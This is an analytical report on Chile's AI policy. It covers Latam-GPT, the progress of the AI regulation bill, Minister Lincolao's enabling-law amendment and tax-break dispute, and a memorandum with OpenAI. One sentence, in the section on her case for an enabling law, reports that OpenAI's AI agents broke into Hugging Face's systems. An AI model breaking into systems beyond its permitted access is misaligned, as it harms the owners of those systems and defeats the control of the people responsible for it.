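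CENIA collected 18 terabytes of text from public web archives and partner institutions. The ministry sent more than 20 official letters asking for data, and many agencies allowed CENIA to copy text from their websites. About 47% of the computing for data processing went to Spanish, 29% to English and 22% to Portuguese. Indigenous peoples and the arts remained poorly represented. CENIA also reviewed 114 documented cases of problems with AI and identified 22 risks relevant to language models.

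Valle's contribution was mainly diplomatic. Between October 2025 and February 2026, his ministry signed agreements with the Dominican Republic, Peru, Mexico, Costa Rica and Panama, and it expected Colombia to follow. It scheduled the project's official launch for 10 February 2026, but the countries did not yet have a joint committee to govern it.

The ministry presented Latam-GPT as a way to reduce technological dependence. It does so only in part, because CENIA based the model on Llama 3.3, which the American company Meta released in December 2024, and did the early training on Amazon's cloud. A planned computing centre at the Universidad de Tarapacá, with 96 specialised processors, would reduce the reliance on Amazon. For now, the region has gained independence mostly through the data it has collected and the skills it has developed. These would not make Latam-GPT a frontier model, but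 they could help a public agency that needs a model familiar with local law and speech.

### Valle and the vote in the Chamber

Valle inherited a bill that the Chamber's science committee had approved in May 2025. Deputies approved its general idea by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The handover report dates this vote to May in the text but to 4 August in a footnote. August is more likely, since the footnote identifies the session, and slides from CCS list the committee's May approval as complete and the floor vote as pending. The vote therefore probably took place about ten days after Valle became minister, and Etcheverry had done most of the work behind it.

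That August the government proposed amendments that recognised the state's role in providing AI infrastructure, tied the bill to the national plan for data centres and called for programmes to teach people about AI, according to CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. These were Valle's main additions, and they put more emphasis on promoting AI while keeping the four risk categories. The committee went through more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October. The full Chamber then voted on the articles and sent the bill to the Senate before the end of the year.

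Valle said that Chile was no longer deciding whether to use AI but "under which rules it will be used". He promised that the bill would protect rights, enable innovation and earn public trust. Etcheverry had made similar arguments, but Valle put more weight on democracy, saying that AI only makes sense if it "expands rights, improves quality of life, and strengthens democracy". The bill set a much lower standard, under which a film recommender needed only to pose no evident risk.

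The text that reached the Senate had 18 permanent articles, down from the 32 the government had proposed. Deputies had added a duty to label AI-generated images, audio, video and text, but they had removed the advisory council and, according to CADE, a dedicated enforcement authority. Without the council, nobody was responsible for proposing the lists that companies were supposed to use to classify their systems. The text still contained offences and penalties, so the Senate would have to clarify who would enforce them.

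In its handover report, the ministry recommended that the next government work from the committee's version of the bill instead of the one the Chamber had sent to the Senate. It also wanted to keep the advisory council and suggested choosing possible members before the law passed. When the ministry finished the report in early 2026, the Senate's science committee had not yet begun to debate the bill.

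## An enabling framework law under Lincolao, since March 2026

Ximena Lincolao called the bill she inherited "incongruent". At the end of August 2026, T13 reported that the government would replace its whole text within days. The government filed the replacement amendment more than three months later, on 4 December, after a dispute with the Finance Ministry and the president's advisers. Lincolao was still minister on 7 December, when Olmos and Rivera described the amendment.

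### Her case for an enabling law

Lincolao explained her reasoning to El Mercurio during a trip to the United States in September. Grupo de Diarios América, a network of Latin American newspapers, republished the interview as GDA's *Es importante que Chile cree tecnología* (2026). With her remarks in Geneva two months earlier, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Chile uses more AI than it used to, but does not create it.
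- People who create a technology know its risks with more certainty, and so know better how to reduce them.
- Choosing between safety and innovation is a "false dilemma".
- Countries are afraid of falling behind, and a law that looks only at risks would slow Chile down.
- Chile therefore needs laws that enable people to build and test AI.

Lincolao is mostly right that Chile doesn't create much AI, and she did say there were areas of progress. Latam-GPT is an exception, but its developers started from an American model. Chile's low output doesn't show that the law is the obstacle. The country has never had an AI statute, so its engineers have not needed an AI permit to build anything. An enabling law could reassure investors and keep Congress from passing the 2024 bill, but there is no existing restriction for it to remove. In Geneva, Lincolao named a different constraint when she said that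 AI depends on computing capacity, which depends on sustainable energy at a reasonable price (GDA's *Actualmente, ninguna de nuestras iniciativas contempla incluir el artículo 8* (2026)).

Her claim about creators holds for some risks. A company that trains a model can inspect the training data and run tests that outsiders can't. But it usually knows less than a hospital does about how doctors will use the product, and it has a financial reason to play down problems. A company can also know a system well and still fail to control it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures, according to GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026).

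On safety, Lincolao answered that her bill would include evaluation of frontier models. This is a sensible reply, but also a concession that creators' knowledge isn't enough, because outside evaluation is most useful when you can't take the developer's word.

The dilemma between safety and innovation is sometimes false. A common international standard, for example, could make a product safer and save a start-up from repeating the same tests in five countries. But in Geneva Lincolao also said that looking only at risks, while every country is experimenting, would "slow the innovation of our country", which is a trade-off between the two, at least for some rules.

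In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026), experts warned in September that the government had to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Lincolao later included "respect for the fundamental rights of people" in her false dilemma and said that fear could not paralyse Chile. That answers people who are afraid of AI in general, but it leaves open who will check a program that rejects a job applicant.

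Her evidence that the world has moved on from fear of AI is fairly thin. Asked in September about AI's risks, she said the global conversation did not centre on them and that countries mainly wanted to avoid falling behind. She had just come from the Council of the Americas, a business organisation, and was on her way to Legistech, a forum on using technology to make laws. People at such events are likely to be enthusiastic about AI.

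In Geneva she also cited the UN's technology envoy, who she said was advising countries to observe how AI works in practice before rushing to legislate, and to use "soft laws" and technical guides. Lincolao took this as support for "a lighter or thinner law", but the advice supports Couve's approach, a policy with no statute, at least as well.

### What the amendment would change

The filed text would let people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, which the 2024 bill didn't require either. The bigger change is probably that it drops that bill's risk categories and fines. Cooperativa reported in October that Lincolao was preparing a text without the categories, and according to Olmos and Rivera, the amendment leaves penalties to other laws.

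This is close to what Amunátegui and colleagues proposed in place of a single AI law. They also wanted Chile's rules to share standards with other countries' rules, and Lincolao said in September that her bill would use international standards and equivalent certifications. But Amunátegui and colleagues wanted Congress to amend the sectoral laws. Leaving penalties to those laws doesn't update them, and a law that assumes a human made the decision may not work well for an automated decision.

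Lincolao also promised regulatory sandboxes with "different levels of observability and regulation", which would let officials watch some experiments more closely than others. Somebody would have to decide which ones, and the obvious basis is how much harm a system could do. The government might therefore still have to sort AI by risk, at least inside the sandboxes.

It is unclear whether the filed amendment includes her promise to evaluate frontier models. Olmos and Rivera's summary doesn't list evaluation among the main points, though a short summary can leave things out. Her draft also changed between September and December, so the interview is weak evidence of what the government filed. An evaluation scheme would need an evaluator. A Chilean institute could test a public model as any customer can, but it would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

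Meanwhile, the Senate had been working on the existing bill. In November, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the bill was advancing and that, according to the Senate, it aimed to regulate each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact. This approach is closer to the 2024 bill's than to Lincolao's.

The amendment left copyright, one of the most contentious subjects, for later debate. Article 8 of the government's reconstruction bill would have let developers train AI on protected works without permission or payment, but the deputies' finance committee rejected it. Lincolao told El Mercurio in July that none of her ministry's initiatives "currently" included the article. On the day the interview appeared, El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported that Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz had promised a "third version"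 of Article 8. Chilean writers and musicians therefore could not take Lincolao's statement about her own ministry's plans as a promise from the whole government.

She wanted public and scientific data, and other data of public interest, to be openly available, with clear rules and safeguards for privacy and security. Whoever owned the data or had a legal mandate over it would decide whether to open it. She thought open data would let start-ups, researchers and states build their own AI systems, so that a few companies or countries didn't control AI.

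### The hospital waiting list under the amendment

Some Chilean hospitals began using AI before there was an enabling law. By March 2024 they were using it to identify priority patients, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Inteligencia Artificial ya detecta redes delictuales, faltas de tránsito y pacientes prioritarios* (2024).

A program that decides who has surgery first would almost certainly have been high-risk under the 2024 bill. Under a law without risk categories, a hospital could start using it without classifying it or taking the bill's precautions for high-risk systems. Any penalty would have to come from health, data protection or other existing law.

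Suppose the program gives lower priority to people who have missed appointments. Rural patients miss more of them because they live further away, so they gradually move down the list. Each patient notices only a long wait, which is normal in a public hospital. Someone has to compare rural patients as a group with urban ones to find the problem. A check before the program goes into use might find it, but a system that relies on individual complaints probably wouldn't.

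But if the program orders the list better than the hospital's current method, every month of compliance work keeps patients waiting in the wrong order for another month. Lincolao's approach is more attractive the better the programs are and the easier it is to correct their mistakes afterwards, but mistakes in ordering a surgery list are often hard to correct.

The amendment's focus on the state could mean imposing duties on public bodies, such as testing for bias, or encouraging them to adopt AI. A public hospital would have to do much more in the first case. Lincolao's public statements lean towards adoption. In Geneva she described AI as "augmented intelligence", a tool for extending human capacity and making better use of resources.

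### The dispute over the tax break

At the start of November, a month before the amendment reached the Senate, Cooperativa reported that Segpres, the Finance Ministry and the president's advisers had objected to Lincolao's draft. The best-documented objection concerns the 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms.

Suppose a company that pays tax at 25% buys servers for US$10 million. Normally it would write them off evenly over five years, deducting US$2 million from its profit and saving US$500,000 in tax each year. With accelerated depreciation of 100%, it deducts the full US$10 million in the first year, saving US$2.5 million that year and nothing in the next four. The total saving is the same, but the state gets its money later, which works like an interest-free loan to the company.

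The Finance Ministry objected to the effect on public revenue and had rejected the benefit by 12 November, when T13 reported the dispute. Lincolao could raise the idea again when the debate turns to tax incentives.

The tax break was also an imperfect fit for her argument. It would have helped profitable firms that buy a lot of equipment, such as data-centre operators. She hopes start-ups will play a large part in making Chile a creator of AI, but a start-up with no profits has nothing yet to deduct the cost of servers from.

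Relations between Lincolao and the rest of the government were poor by then. In mid-November the government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, said the ministry "has not worked as we expected" and that presidential advisers had gone there to help. Lincolao replied that colleagues should talk to her before talking to the press. Her undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, resigned on 19 November, while the ministry still had to finish the amendment and defend a new agreement with OpenAI. The government filed the amendment 15 days later, so the resignation can't have delayed it by much.

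### Jobs, training and schools

Lincolao accepts that AI will increase unemployment, as she told Gómez in October, and is relying on training. She called her plan for workers clear, but she also heavily emphasized people teaching themselves: "There's YouTube, there are classes."

Free lessons help a young programmer, but they do less for a 55-year-old call-centre worker who has just lost her job. She needs an income while she retrains, and even with the lessons she has to guess which skills employers will want in a year. Couve's policy had at least promised support for families while workers changed jobs.

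Lincolao has said more about schools. She wants children to learn to create AI, which for her means a strong grounding in mathematics, reading and writing, and "not losing sight of" quantum technology. She said this did not mean an AI would teach them. In Geneva she asked governments to treat education as a continuum and give technical education more prominence.

She also sees education as a form of governance. She argued that the better citizens understand AI, the better a society can guide its ethics, through what she called "self-governance". Informed citizens would help with AI they can see, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can do little about a ranking program they don't know exists.

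### Geneva, New York and Washington

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, Lincolao used part of her speech to present Chile as a "trusted partner" for AI infrastructure. She cited 95% connectivity, an electricity system with 65% renewable capacity, critical minerals, and desalination and water treatment for industry. These are good reasons to put data centres in Chile, but hosting them does not mean the country will develop its own AI.

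Besides her proposal on education, she proposed that the other governments adapt serious international standards and certifications, promote open data, and build a multilateral network of sandboxes with common criteria. The network is probably the most useful idea for a small country. If Peru accepted Chilean test results, a Chilean start-up would not have to repeat the tests there. The governments would first need to agree on what counts as passing, which is hard if one wants to prevent harm and another mainly wants to attract investment.

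Lincolao raised shared standards again in September, when she travelled to the United States with President Kast and other ministers. Corvalán reported that she went on from New York to Washington with a delegation whose programme included NASA and the White House. She told El Mercurio that countries were asking for common AI standards to avoid duplicating work, and that they could compete better with the great powers by working together.

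### The memorandum with OpenAI

In November Lincolao returned to the United States and signed a three-page memorandum of understanding with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It was her second AI agreement in a week, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). In the text, which El Mercurio obtained, the two sides agreed to explore using OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, in the Chilean state, to train civil servants and to support start-ups. They also listed opportunities in health, education and research. The agreement is part of the OpenAI for Countries programme, which Lincolao said Chile was the first Latin American country to join. She added that the Foreign Ministry had reviewed and authorised the document.

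The memorandum commits neither side to minimum purchases, investment or building infrastructure in Chile. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects. OpenAI's representatives will meet the ministry every month, which gives the company regular access to a possible customer. The terms also include confidentiality, according to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). Opposition politicians took the matter to the comptroller, who checks whether government actions are legal.

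Most of the criticism was about personal data. Gael Yeomans, a deputy and president of the left-wing Frente Amplio, formally asked Lincolao for an explanation. She said in CNN Chile's *Diputada Yeomans (FA) oficia a ministra Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026) that the government had signed the deal without explaining what would happen to Chileans' data.

Lincolao answered that "there is no exchange of data". She said that the parties to a memorandum explore and talk, and that any handover of data happens later, through a purchase or a public tender (Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026)). She seems to be right about the document, since Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) confirmed that it doesn't authorise OpenAI to enter state databases.

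But her answer covers only the present. Under the memorandum, future contracts will set the terms for handling and securing data. The researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa that such contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. This could happen without anyone deciding that OpenAI should hold most of the state's data, because once civil servants have trained on its tools for free, each agency has a good practical reason to buy them. Open tenders would reduce the risk, as would requiring that agencies be able to move their data to another supplier.

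Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who won Chile's national prize for applied sciences, asked whether the country wanted to depend on "a company with so little ethics". Among supporters, Patricio Cofré of the consultancy EY said that training officials would simplify procedures and improve service, as long as the state had clear rules on data and measurable results. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing UDI, congratulated Lincolao and compared the existing state to a pedal-powered tank.

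The agreement fits poorly with Lincolao's wish for Chile to create AI. Apart from the support for start-ups, it mostly helps the state adopt an American company's products, and she says Chile already adopts AI. She could reply that officials and founders learn by using the best tools available, which is partly true. By 23 November the comptroller had asked the ministry for details of the deal, and Lincolao was defending it by saying that Chile wants to play in the "big leagues" of global innovation (CNN Chile, *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global*, 2026).
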